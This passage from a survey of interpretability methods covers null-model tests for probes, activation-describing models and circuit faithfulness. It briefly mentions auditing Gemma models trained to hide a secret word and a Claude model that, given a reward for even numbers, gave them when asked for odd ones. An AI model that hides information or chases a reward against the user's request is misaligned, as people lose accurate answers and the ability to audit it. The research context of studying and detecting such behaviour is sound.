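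Two further checks suggested that this was also a parasite feature. When Sutter, Yao and colleagues plotted the two coordinates, sums with and without a carry differed along one diagonal, while the model's answer changed along the other. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, which the model does compute, the same direction can both distinguish the inputs and change the answer. When they removed the two dimensions from the model's activations, accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% when they removed two random dimensions instead. Models can sometimes compensate for a removed part, so the small drop does not completely rule out that Llama uses these dimensions when it adds.

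## Comparing an explanation with one made without the trained model

Years before anyone matched algorithms to untrained language models, people who work with probes had run into a similar problem.

### Probes and control tasks

A researcher trains a probe to predict some property, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, from a network's activations. If the probe is accurate on new text, the activations must contain information about that property. But probes often do almost as well on random networks. Most words have a usual part of speech, and random layers preserve information about the input word, as the autoencoder experiments also showed. So a probe can learn each word's usual part of speech even if the network has learned no grammar.

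In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe can memorise. Their control task gives each word a random tag that stays the same every time the word occurs, so "dog" might always count as a verb. Knowing grammar doesn't help with this task, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

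They used a set of 45 tags and ELMo, a 2018 language model with two layers above its word embeddings. For comparison, they passed the same trained embeddings through untrained layers. The table gives percentages for a linear probe.

| Activations | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layers | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

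A probe predicts the real tags only slightly more accurately from ELMo's second layer than from the untrained layers. But it is much worse at recognising individual words from the second layer, so more of its accuracy there must come from something else, which Hewitt and Liang take to be properties that emerged in training.

The result also depends on the probe. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% on the real tags and 92.8% on the random ones, so we can learn very little about ELMo from its score on the real tags. A probe with only 10 hidden units scored 97.2% on the real tags and 80.6% on the random ones.

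Training made a clearer difference on a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically. The answer for a given word changes from sentence to sentence, so a dictionary is less useful. The simplest probe scored 79.9% on the untrained layers, and 89.7% and 84.5% on ELMo's two layers.

### A dead salmon and a random language model

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions shown. The standard analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number, so some looked significant by chance.

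*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem, and cites the random-network results for heatmaps, sparse autoencoders and causal abstraction as examples. For the paper's own demonstration, the researchers fed 300 sentences from film reviews to a BERT model with random weights. They averaged the activations over each sentence and looked for correlations between the main directions of variation in each layer and whether the review was positive. Several correlations were nominally significant, and a simple probe predicted the sentiment better than chance.

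At the usual threshold of 0.05, about ten in 200 correlations between unrelated things will pass by luck, and a standard correction for multiple comparisons removes most of these. The probe's success is harder to dismiss because luck doesn't explain it. But guessing is the wrong comparison for the probe if the claim is about what the network learned.

The paper therefore proposes a significance test against null models, which are systems known to lack the mechanism in question. The researcher chooses a test statistic, a number that measures how well an explanation fits. For a probe this could be its accuracy on new text, and for a heatmap the correlation between its scores and the real effects of changing the input. The researcher computes the statistic for the trained network, then repeats the whole analysis on *B* null models, training a new probe for each. The p-value is

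p = (1 + number of null results at least as large as the observed one) / (B + 1)

Suppose a probe is 80% accurate on a trained network. The researcher randomizes the network 99 times, and on four of these versions a new probe reaches 80% or more. Then

p = (1 + 4) / (99 + 1) = 0.05

If training had made no difference, the trained network would be one of 100 interchangeable networks, with a 5% chance of ranking in the top five. The added 1 counts the trained network itself. Without it, a network that beat all 99 others would get a p-value of zero, which 99 comparisons can't justify. With B null models, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so 20 null models are enough to get below 0.05.

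### Three probing results under the test

The paper applied the test to three probing tasks, with 100 null models each. On film-review sentiment, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on randomized versions. Averaging a random network's activations over a sentence presumably preserves a rough record of its words, and words such as "awful" are strong clues to the sentiment. This probe's accuracy is therefore no evidence of what BERT learned. The result doesn't rule out that BERT learned something about sentiment, and probes on its later layers were starting to do better than those on the random networks, though not significantly.

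For parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers still did significantly better than the random networks, and their lead was much smaller than their lead over a baseline that always guesses the most common tag. According to the paper, this doesn't show that the other layers lack the information. Much of it is available in the word embeddings and is still present after the random layers.

The third task came from research on whether language models contain a map of the world. A linear probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using a Pythia model with 160 million parameters. This time the null models kept the trained embeddings, and only the layers above were random. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end, while the trained layers did slightly better than the random ones. By the final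 layers, the trained model was about 25 standard deviations above the null average, so the difference was not due to chance. But it was only a modest improvement on what the embeddings already contained, which a p-value alone would not show.

### Choosing the null model

The third task's result would have been different if the researchers had also randomized the embeddings. The embeddings' geographic information came from training, so it would have counted in the full model's favor. With the trained embeddings kept, the comparison measures only what the later layers add. The paper lists several null models and recommends that researchers report which they used.

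| Null model | What it leaves in place | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | the architecture and the input | Could an untrained network of this design give the same result? |
| One block of layers random | the rest of the trained network | Does the result depend on what that block learned? |
| Activations rotated at random | all distances and angles between activation vectors | Does the result depend on particular units? |
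| Earlier checkpoint | the architecture and part of the training | Did the result appear only later in training? |
| Shuffled labels | the trained network and its activations | Do the activations have any relation to the labels? |

A badly chosen null can make a test useless. Rotating the activations doesn't affect an ordinary linear probe, because a new probe trained on them can rotate its weights to match, but it is a serious test of a claim that one particular unit detects French, for example. Shuffled labels are too easy to beat if the claim is about learning, since the random BERT's activations were also related to the sentiment labels. Checkpoints from a single training run are not independent random draws, so the formula doesn't give a valid p-value for them, though they can still show when a result first appears.

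### When several explanations pass

*The Dead Salmons* calls removing these false positives "a low bar" and uses a tiny network to show why. The input X is 0 or 1. Two units, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1, so the output always equals X.

A researcher looks for the circuit responsible for the network's output and tests each candidate by setting every unit outside it to 0. The circuit containing only A, the one containing only B, and the one containing both all reproduce every output. All three would easily outperform a randomized network that no longer copied its input, but they are incompatible accounts of how the network works. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't narrow them down to one, because the A-only and B-only circuits are the same size.

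This is non-identifiability, which means that the evidence doesn't single out one explanation. The paper defines it by treating an explanation *e* as a simpler model that answers questions about the network. Its error is

L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

where D measures how far apart two answers are. An explanation is identifiable if exactly one candidate has the lowest error. In the example, the only question was what the network outputs for each input, and three candidates had an error of zero.

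More interventions can help rule out candidate circuits. If the researcher sets A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1, but the B-only circuit predicts 0 because it leaves A out. Setting B to 1 rules out the A-only circuit in the same way, leaving only the circuit with both units. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidates. The paper recommends that researchers who can't separate them report the whole set, which here means reporting that either pathway suffices.

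The paper argues that anyone who objects that a network implements one real algorithm, whatever our evidence, still needs evidence that singles out that algorithm. This seems right, and it also means that a significance test can reject an explanation but cannot establish one.

### Descriptions that may not need the activations

Some newer methods use one language model to describe another's activations in ordinary words. The describer is itself a capable model, so the obvious comparison is with what it would say without the activations.

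*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026; first posted in 2025) made this comparison for two methods. Patchscopes copies the activation of one token into the describer while the describer processes a prompt such as "The name of the city is", and needs no extra training. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains the describer to answer questions about the activations of a whole passage. The models were Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B, and in the main experiments each described a copy of itself.

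Six tasks from earlier work required facts such as a country's currency, an athlete's sport or a star's constellation. In the comparison condition, the same model received the original text and the question, but no activations. The table gives average accuracy.

| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

Patchscopes did worst, even though it had one attempt for every layer of the describer and was counted as correct if any attempt was right. With Llama, LIT was significantly better than the text-only model on both athlete tasks. Some of this advantage may have come from LIT's training in giving short answers, since only the first 20 tokens of an answer counted.

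Li and colleagues then trained another model to reconstruct the input text from Llama's activations, and gave the reconstructed text to an ordinary copy of Llama. The copy's average over the six tasks was again 0.64. A describer can evidently recover enough of the text from activations to answer from its own knowledge, a shortcut known as text inversion. This doesn't prove that LIT takes that shortcut, but these tasks can't rule it out.

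### Facts that only one model knows

To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues invented people with six attributes each, such as country of origin and favourite food. They trained the target, but not the describer, on biographies of these people and interviews with them. The describer then had to answer questions using the target's activations for text that named a person without giving the attributes.

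In the first version, people's attributes fitted their names; for example, someone with an Italian name came from Italy. LIT named the right country 72% of the time, compared with 36% for text alone. In the second version, the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, and LIT's accuracy fell to 3%. Its answers matched the original attributes more often than the shuffled ones the target had learned. In a third version with made-up names and attributes, both methods scored zero on every question.

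They also reversed the roles, so that the describer knew about the made-up people and the target didn't. A describer that reported only what the target knew should have scored zero, but LIT scored between 12% and 45%. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so lucky guesses may explain some of these scores, though probably not the higher ones.

The reversed experiment is the stronger evidence because the describer gave information that the target could not have supplied. The zeros are harder to interpret because a fact stored in the weights may not appear in the activations when the model merely reads a name. In a larger version of the made-up data, a linear probe trained on the target's activations averaged only about 25%.

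### Replies from newer describers

In response, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained describers on about a million varied examples and repeated the test with shuffled attributes on their own data. On three open models, accuracy rose from about 5% without the training to about 14% with it. On Claude Haiku 3.5 it reached 35%, but the choice of training mixture made no clear difference there.

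The better evidence comes from a test on 20 copies of Gemma-2-9B, each of which other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The describer had never been given activations from a fine-tuned model, but it found the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best competing interpretability method. The word was not in the text, so text inversion can't explain the successes.

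*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) makes this argument with a cleaner comparison. The same text went through three copies of a model, each with a different secret word, and the describer gave three different answers. Only the weights changed, as in the randomization test for heatmaps.

Describers did badly on other tests. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* tested one on 54 neutral fragments, such as "No, because it's a", which Qwen3-32B had written both when a problem was complete and when some information was missing. The words were identical, but the model's internal state should have differed. The describer gave the same answer in 53 of 54 cases. On subjects censored in China, it sometimes revealed more without any activations than with them. But it was not ignoring the activations altogether, because it could detect a slight artificial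 push towards talking like a pirate before the change was noticeable in the text.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built the check into training. One model describes an activation in words, a second reconstructs the activation from the description alone, and both train to reduce the reconstruction error. They concede that a model given the full input would probably score high on all five of their main evaluations, so they use those evaluations only to compare autoencoders with each other.

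The researchers also edited the descriptions. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had a prompt in which even numbers earned a reward, and it gave even numbers when the user asked for odd ones. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. A describer that only paraphrased the prompt might also have mentioned the reward, but the edit shows that the description corresponds to something that affects the answer.

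Individual statements in these descriptions remain unreliable, even when a description clearly belongs to the right activation. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that a true account of an activation beat accounts of other activations in all 320 comparisons, but beat fluent accounts containing one or more false claims only 56% to 64% of the time.

The text-only comparison also depends on which model reads the text. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, the period of a book and a writer's native language. With almost every wording of the question, Qwen was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better from the text alone. The descriptions revealed information that Qwen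 couldn't otherwise report, but most of it was about the text.

Bazzani and Mossing contrast this with a question about the model itself, namely whether a misleading hint caused a wrong answer. They showed Qwen 30 questions with the right option marked, then one with a wrong option marked. If Qwen got the last question wrong, they removed the hint to see whether the answer changed, and a judge tried to infer the result from the description. Performance improved early in the autoencoder's training, then plateaued. They suspect the activations contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise.

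*Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no benefit from such tools on a broader version of this question. As Anthropic describes the set-up, Claude Opus 4.8 read a transcript and estimated the probability that a particular edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. In some conditions it could also make five queries about the target model's activations. None of the three tools improved on the transcript alone, although similar tools had clearly helped uncover behaviour that researchers deliberately trained into a model. For claims where the edit did change the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output explicitly stated the cause only 0.6% of the time, so Claude had to guess the cause from the concepts that appeared near the behaviour.

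## Circuits that reproduce right answers but miss the errors

A circuit is a direct claim about which components or connections cause an answer, unlike most descriptions of activations in words. Researchers can test a circuit by disabling everything else in the model, and they call it faithful if the behaviour remains. But they usually choose tasks that the model does well and average the results over many prompts, so a circuit can score very well without reproducing the model's wrong answers.

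### Disabling everything outside the circuit

Circuits in language models consist mostly of attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLPs, which process each token separately. At each token, a head computes a query, compares it with a key for every token so far, and copies information mainly from the tokens whose keys match best. Each head and MLP adds its output to a running total that all later heads and MLPs take as input. Researchers can therefore draw the model as a graph, with an edge from each component to every later one, and specify a circuit by its components or its edges.

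To find a circuit by hand, researchers usually start at the output and work backwards. They replace one head's contribution with its value from a different prompt, and keep the head if the answer changes a lot. Automated methods do something similar for thousands of edges. ACDC tests edges one at a time and drops those whose removal hardly changes the output. EAP-IG estimates each edge's effect from gradients, and Edge Pruning trains an on-off gate for every edge.

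The search for a circuit usually depends on right answers. In *MIB*, a benchmark for these methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) write that a model should generally do a task well for an analysis of its mechanism to be meaningful. *Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of how language models close nested brackets, gives no circuits for tasks on which a model's accuracy was zero, because its patching method requires some right answers.

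The value that replaces a disabled component also matters. Suppose a head outputs 4 or 6 depending on which name a text repeats, and later layers rely on a value in that range. Zero ablation gives them 0, which they may never have received in training. Mean ablation gives them the average, 5, which removes the information about the name but keeps what the prompts have in common. Resample ablation uses the value from another prompt, such as 4, which is realistic but may point to the wrong name. Optimal ablation uses a constant optimised to change the model's output as little as possible.

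Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, introduced optimal ablation to separate two kinds of damage. Ablation deletes information the model needs, but the replacement can also insert false information, which they call spoofing. They tested single components of GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. For the median component, optimal ablation did 33% as much damage as mean ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 11% as much as replacement with zeros. They attribute the rest of the damage from those three methods to spoofing.

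### A circuit of 26 heads for finding the recipient

The most studied circuit in a language model is the one GPT-2 small uses for the indirect-object task. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found it by hand in *Interpretability in the Wild*. In one of their examples, Mary and John go to the store, John gives a drink to someone, and the model should answer "Mary". The circuit finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice and outputs the other. It uses 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven groups.

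| Group | Heads | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | the word after the first "John" | record that the word before it was "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | the second "John" | find the first "John" and pass on its position |
| Induction | 4 | the second "John" | do the same, using the record left by the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition | 4 | the last word | steer the name movers away from "John" |
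| Name mover | 3 | the last word | attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | the last word | lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | the last word | copy the name if the name movers are disabled |

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues left the MLPs active and replaced the output of every attention head outside the circuit with its average over prompts that mention three different names. They then measured the logit difference, the model's raw score for the right name minus its score for the repeated one. It averaged 3.56 in the full model and 3.10 in the circuit, or 87% as much.

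Disabling all the name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested whether the circuit and the full model still behaved alike when the same heads were disabled in both. They did when the heads were a random selection or a whole group. But when the researchers searched for the worst case, they found sets of heads for which the two logit differences were as much as 3.09 apart. The full model evidently has mechanisms for finding the name that are missing from the circuit.

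Wang and colleagues did use the circuit to predict one kind of error. The circuit relies on detecting which name occurs twice, so repeating both names should cause errors. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the gift, GPT-2 gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding a sentence that mentioned John instead lowered the rate to 0.4%. They concede that someone could have thought of such texts without the circuit. The experiment also doesn't explain why GPT-2 gets 0.7% of ordinary prompts wrong.

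### One circuit with many faithfulness scores

The 87% figure depends on how the circuit is tested. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, re-evaluated the same circuit with other reasonable choices. Its scores were substantially higher when they ablated edges instead of whole heads. Scores were lower when they replaced activations with resampled values instead of averages, and when the test did not distinguish between token positions. Some combinations of choices gave scores above 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did, and others gave scores below 0%, meaning the circuit favoured the wrong name.

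Miller and colleagues conclude that "the task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology". Zero ablation removes even the information that a name should come next, so the circuit must include the components that supply it. Mean ablation leaves that information in place, so the circuit needs only the components that choose between the names. They also studied a tiny model that reports what share of the characters so far are the letter x. One of its connections carries useful information only about each character's position. That connection belongs in the circuit if ablation sets it to zero, but not if ablation replaces its value with the one from another text, because the positions are the same in both.

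Scores also varied widely between prompts, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue that such extremes are largely harmless. The score is a ratio, so if the model's logit difference is only 0.01 and the circuit's is 1, the result is 10,000%, even though both favour the same name. More seriously, when they looked for a separate circuit for each prompt in a test of subject-verb agreement, the circuits fell into two groups with almost no overlap, depending on the sentence template. A circuit averaged over many templates may therefore describe none of them well.

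Disagreements between a circuit and the full model on single prompts can also be real. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) searched for the worst cases by comparing the output probabilities of the indirect-object circuit and the full model on a million pairs of prompts and replacement prompts. In one prompt, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house and Jacob gives someone a necklace. GPT-2 answered "Stephen", but the circuit answered "Jacob" with high confidence. The circuit did especially badly on prompts about a kiss or a necklace. A circuit for completing a range of years did much better.

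### Agreement on right and wrong answers

In the necklace example, the model was right and the circuit was wrong. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, from September 2026, examines the opposite case. Zhang and colleagues sorted prompts by whether the model had answered correctly, then measured how often a circuit gave the same answer as the model in each group. Error agreement is this rate on the prompts the model got wrong. The circuit must give the same wrong answer as the model, so a correct answer counts as a failure.

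GPT-2 chose the wrong name in 884 of 100,000 indirect-object prompts. The table shows each circuit's percent agreement with GPT-2, first on the prompts GPT-2 got right and then on those it got wrong.

| Circuit | Mean ablation | Resample ablation | Optimal ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by hand, 26 heads | 99.5 / 15.2 | 91.2 / 40.6 | 100.0 / 10.0 |
| ACDC, 402 edges | 97.3 / 11.8 | 91.5 / 24.8 | 99.7 / 8.1 |
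| EAP-IG, 6,498 edges | 99.1 / 41.7 | 97.8 / 51.4 | 99.8 / 44.0 |
| Edge Pruning, about 260 edges | 98.3 / 11.4 | 93.7 / 17.6 | 99.2 / 15.2 |

Under mean ablation, the circuits reproduced 97.3% to 99.5% of GPT-2's right answers but only 11.4% to 41.7% of its errors. The hand-made circuit had a conventional faithfulness score of 0.956, where 1 is a perfect match, but failed to reproduce about 85% of the errors. EAP-IG's circuit reproduced the largest share of errors and was about 16 times as large as ACDC's.

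Error agreement means little on its own, because with only two names to choose from, a coin toss would match GPT-2 about 50% of the time, both on prompts GPT-2 gets right and on those it gets wrong. Resampling raised the hand-made circuit's error agreement to 40.6%, but it also made the circuit wrong on nearly 9% of the prompts GPT-2 gets right, so some of the improvement may be noise. Under mean ablation, the same circuit chose the wrong name on 0.5% of the prompts GPT-2 got right and 15.2% of those it got wrong. This roughly 30-fold difference shows that the circuit contains part of what causes GPT-2's errors.

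The second task uses a four-layer, attention-only model. The model reads a Python function's argument list and a partly written description of the arguments, called a docstring, and has to name the next argument. Zhang and colleagues scored the model's choice among 14 candidates, and it was wrong on 3,536 of 10,000 prompts. Under mean ablation, a hand-made circuit of eight attention heads matched the model's output on 77.1% of right answers and 35.8% of errors. Resampling narrowed the gap from 41 points to 8, but mainly by lowering the match on right answers to 47.2%.

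Under mean ablation, the EAP-IG circuit for this task matched 65.6% of the model's right answers and 69.4% of its errors. Under resampling, it matched 66.3% of both. Guessing among 14 candidates would match about 7%, so a circuit can evidently capture errors about as well as right answers. Under optimal ablation, however, this circuit matched 89.9% of right answers and 60.0% of errors.

Zhang and colleagues also used six settings from the MIB benchmark. Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 2B and Qwen-2.5 0.5B answered difficult multiple-choice science questions, Llama and Gemma also answered easier ones, and Llama did subtraction. The researchers extracted EAP-IG circuits of several sizes, starting at 0.1% of the edges. With 1% of the edges, Gemma's circuit for the difficult questions reproduced 80.3% of Gemma's right answers but 54.4% of its errors.

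Mueller and colleagues designed one of the benchmark's scores to measure how closely a circuit matches the model, including its unwanted behaviour. A perfect match scores 0, and Gemma's circuits for the difficult questions scored 0.055. This score averages over all circuit sizes, so a circuit as small as 1% has little effect on it. It also compares the right answer only with the answer that would be right for an altered prompt, so the wrong option that the model chose may not affect the score.

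### How an overall score conceals the errors

Zhang and colleagues tested the hand-made indirect-object circuit again on 26,000 new prompts, under mean ablation. GPT-2 got 25,775 right and 225 wrong. The circuit agreed with it on 99.34% of the right answers and 14.22% of the errors, so its overall agreement was

(0.9934 × 25,775 + 0.1422 × 225) / 26,000 ≈ (25,605 + 32) / 26,000 ≈ 0.986

or 98.6%. The circuit missed 193 of the 225 errors, but reproducing every one of them would have added only 0.7 percentage points.

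A rule that always picked the right name would agree with GPT-2 on 99.1% of the prompts and reproduce none of its errors. The circuit behaves rather like that rule, since it picked the right name 25,798 times, slightly more often than GPT-2.

### Rare errors, close calls and biased outputs

The methods that search for circuits may miss errors because their prompts produce so few. GPT-2 gave wrong answers to only 135 of the 13,000 indirect-object prompts used for discovery. The three automated methods select circuits to match the model's full output probabilities on all prompts, whether or not its answer is right, but the 1% it gets wrong can have little influence on the result.

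The rarity of errors only partly explains why circuits miss them. Gemma got 38.4% of the discovery questions wrong in the difficult science set, and its circuits still missed more errors than right answers at most sizes. When Zhang and colleagues gave errors half the total weight in an ACDC run on the indirect-object task, agreement on errors rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on right answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. Since GPT-2 gives about 112 right answers for every wrong one, the circuit would lose about 31 matches on right answers for each error it gained.

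Errors may also be close calls. If a model prefers the wrong name by a tiny margin, a slight inaccuracy in the circuit can reverse the choice. To check this, Zhang and colleagues paired each error with a right answer that the model had chosen by nearly the same margin. On the difficult questions, Llama's circuit with 2% of the edges agreed with the model on 80.0% of all right answers but only 46.7% of the paired ones, below the 54.9% for errors. That circuit was bad at close calls in general, and it did no worse on errors once the margins were matched. On the easier questions, agreement for Gemma's larger circuits was still 15 to 21 points lower on errors than on the paired right answers.

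On the indirect-object task, close calls explain very little of the gap in agreement between right answers and errors. Under mean ablation, the hand-made circuit agreed with GPT-2 on 94.9% of right answers and 14.8% of errors among the matched prompts. The gap stayed above 20 points for all twelve combinations of circuit and ablation in the table. When GPT-2 is nearly undecided, these circuits tend towards the right name.

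The hand-made circuit misses most of GPT-2's errors even after correction for a constant bias toward the right name. Zhang and colleagues added a fixed amount to the circuit's score for the repeated name, large enough to lower its agreement on right answers from 99.34% to 98.93%. This raised error agreement only from 14.22% to 20.44%, so the circuit must lack information about which prompts mislead GPT-2.

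A correction worked much better for Qwen on the difficult science questions. Using a separate constant for each answer option raised the circuit's agreement with Qwen from 38.5% to 62.8% on wrong answers and from 59.3% to 70.3% on right ones. Presumably Qwen prefers some answer options to others, and the circuit had lost those preferences.

### Restoring the missing heads

To find what the hand-made circuit lacked, Zhang and colleagues searched for heads to add to it. They considered 3,574 possible additions, each a rule that restores one head at one kind of position, such as the recipient's name or the last word. At every step, they used gradients to pick promising additions, then tested these exactly on 42,584 training prompts. Their scoring rewarded agreement with the model's errors, penalised losses on right answers beyond half a percentage point, and applied a small penalty for each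 addition.

The final version added 63 rules. On the 26,000 new prompts, agreement on errors rose from 14.22% to 75.11%, while agreement on right answers fell from 99.34% to 98.93%. The larger circuit reproduced 137 more of the model's errors but 106 fewer of its right answers, so overall agreement rose by only about 0.1 points. Random additions with the same structure reached between 17.33% and 41.33% on errors, so size alone does not explain the improvement. Under resampling, the larger circuit agreed with the model more often than the smaller one did on both errors and right answers.

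The rules make the explanation much larger. The original has 26 heads at particular positions, and the rules restore about 62 more outputs on a typical prompt. The loss on right answers was also greater in a further check on 5,200 prompts, at 0.85 points.

Zhang and colleagues then studied how the additions produced the 137 newly matched errors. In one text, Sara and Courtney go to the hospital and Courtney gives someone a bone. The right answer is "Sara", but GPT-2 answers "Courtney". The added heads supply information about the object, "bone", which changes the input to the S-inhibition heads at the second mention of Courtney. Their output then makes the name movers attend more to "Courtney", which they copy.

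Inserting the changed S-inhibition signal into the queries of the original circuit's name movers, including the negative and backup ones, made the circuit give the wrong name on 120 of the 137 prompts. In another test, replacing the information about the object with information from a version of the same text that used the word "snack" restored the right answer on 107 of the prompts. Holding the S-inhibition outputs fixed removed 68 of those corrections, so much of the object's influence passes through these heads, but not all of it.

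In the other mechanism, five heads in the first layer change how later layers represent the recipient's name, which is the right answer. This changes the keys that the name movers match against. In a text where the answer should be "Katie", a name mover retrieves "Katie" less and a negative name mover retrieves it more. Both changes favour the wrong name, "Vanessa". Inserting only these changed keys into the original circuit reproduced 35 of the 137 errors, and changing the keys at other positions reproduced none. Since 120 and 35 add up to more than 137, at least 18 errors can arise through either mechanism.

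In both mechanisms, heads from the original circuit produce the wrong name once they receive the missing input, so the errors do not come from an entirely separate circuit. The first mechanism also fits the earlier evidence, from kisses and necklaces, that the object affects which name GPT-2 chooses. Wang and colleagues' account has no step that depends on the object.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, found another effect of the object. GPT-2 small failed on 93.3% of prompts about "the keys" but only 7.5% of prompts about seven other objects. They counted anything except the right name as a failure, so many of the failures may have been ordinary words such as "the" rather than the wrong name. The sparse autoencoder feature most strongly associated with failure was labeled as relating to cryptographic keys. Removing it did not help, and accuracy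 on "the keys" prompts went from 6.7% to 4.4%. The feature apparently responded to the word "keys" without causing the failures.

### Why matching the errors is not enough

Zhang and colleagues call error reproduction a necessary but not sufficient test of a circuit. It is necessary because a developer cannot use a circuit that answers "Sara" to learn why GPT-2 answered "Courtney". That argument applies to circuits meant to explain everything the model does with these prompts. Mueller and colleagues also recognise a more modest aim, finding the components that help a model do a task well, and score it separately. By that standard, the 26 heads are still a good account of how GPT-2 finds the right name.

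Error agreement is not a sufficient test because a circuit can give the same wrong answer for a different reason. The constants that improved Qwen's circuit reproduced many errors without restoring any of the model's computation. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found two very different subnetworks of GPT-2 that both did the indirect-object task with 100% accuracy. They had 1,158 and 1,289 edges but shared only 96. A subnetwork that is always right cannot reproduce any errors the model makes on those prompts, so error agreement could count against both. But two subnetworks that differ just as much might also match every error.

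Zhang and colleagues limit their conclusions to the tasks, models and extraction methods they tested. They traced mechanisms for only one circuit, and only for the errors that their additions recovered, leaving 56 of the 225 errors unmatched. They also don't know which property of a word like "bone" changes GPT-2's answer. They recommend reporting agreement on right answers and on errors separately, at several circuit sizes, and stating the ablation method. For tasks with more than two possible answers, they also suggest reporting how often the circuit corrects the model's error and how often it makes a different one.

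## Right and wrong answers produced by the same components

Zhang and colleagues showed, by restoring the heads that feed into them, that some of GPT-2's errors with names arose in heads its circuit already contained. A complete circuit might therefore look the same for right and wrong answers. In an earlier study, *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) gave GPT-2 short texts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and looked for the components that make it continue with a number above 32. A few attention heads pick out the 32, and later MLPs raise the probability of larger numbers. This circuit kept 89.5% of the model's preference for valid years when the rest of the model received a different start year. In sentences where an earlier year is correct, GPT-2 still predicts a later one, because it uses "the exact same circuit". The explanation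 "find the year and favour larger ones" is therefore accurate whether GPT-2's answer is right or wrong.

### A comparison that depends on the prompt's format

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct sometimes answers that 9.11 is bigger than 9.8. Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, put the same question to the model in three formats. The model was right when "Answer:" followed the question, wrong when the prompt marked the question with "Q:" and the reply with "A:", and nearly always wrong with its official chat template.

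Sandoval then copied activations from a run with the right answer into a run with the wrong one. Copying a whole layer's activations produced gibberish. Copying only the output of layer 10's attention heads corrected the answer, and copying that output from the wrong run into the right one caused the error.

Using ACDC, Sandoval found that the circuits for the right and wrong answers shared 100% of their primary edges. But in layer 25, one neuron was 5.0 times as active for the right answer, and another was 4.0 times as active for the wrong one. With sparse autoencoders, Sandoval found that the two formats shared only two of their 20 main features at layer 7, but 16 at layer 10. Even shared features differed in strength. One in layer 29 had an activity of 19.0 for the right answer and 6.8 for the wrong one. Sandoval concludes that the error comes from the same components working at different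 strengths, not from a separate circuit.

That conclusion is plausible, but this study is weak evidence for it. The paper doesn't define "primary" or give the number of edges. The evidence from the two neurons is only correlational, because Sandoval did not change their activity to see whether the answer changed. The 1,000 trials per format add little, since the model always chose its most probable token and should give the same answer to the same prompt every time. In a comparison of several models, Sandoval reports error rates such as 95% from ten runs each, which is impossible because ten runs can only give multiples of 10%.

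The paper also contradicts itself. An appendix lists the "Q:" and "A:" prompt as the one that works, although the main text says it is the one that fails. The text reports that the repair worked for 80% of five pairs of decimals, but the table of results shows the error in only two pairs and a successful repair in one. The introduction states that the repair needs all 32 attention heads in layer 10, while the main result is that any eight even-numbered heads are enough and odd-numbered heads never work. The numbering of heads is arbitrary, so there is no obvious reason why training would produce this pattern. The case illustrates how shared components could give opposite answers, but it covers essentially one question put to one model.

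### Many weak rules behind one subtraction

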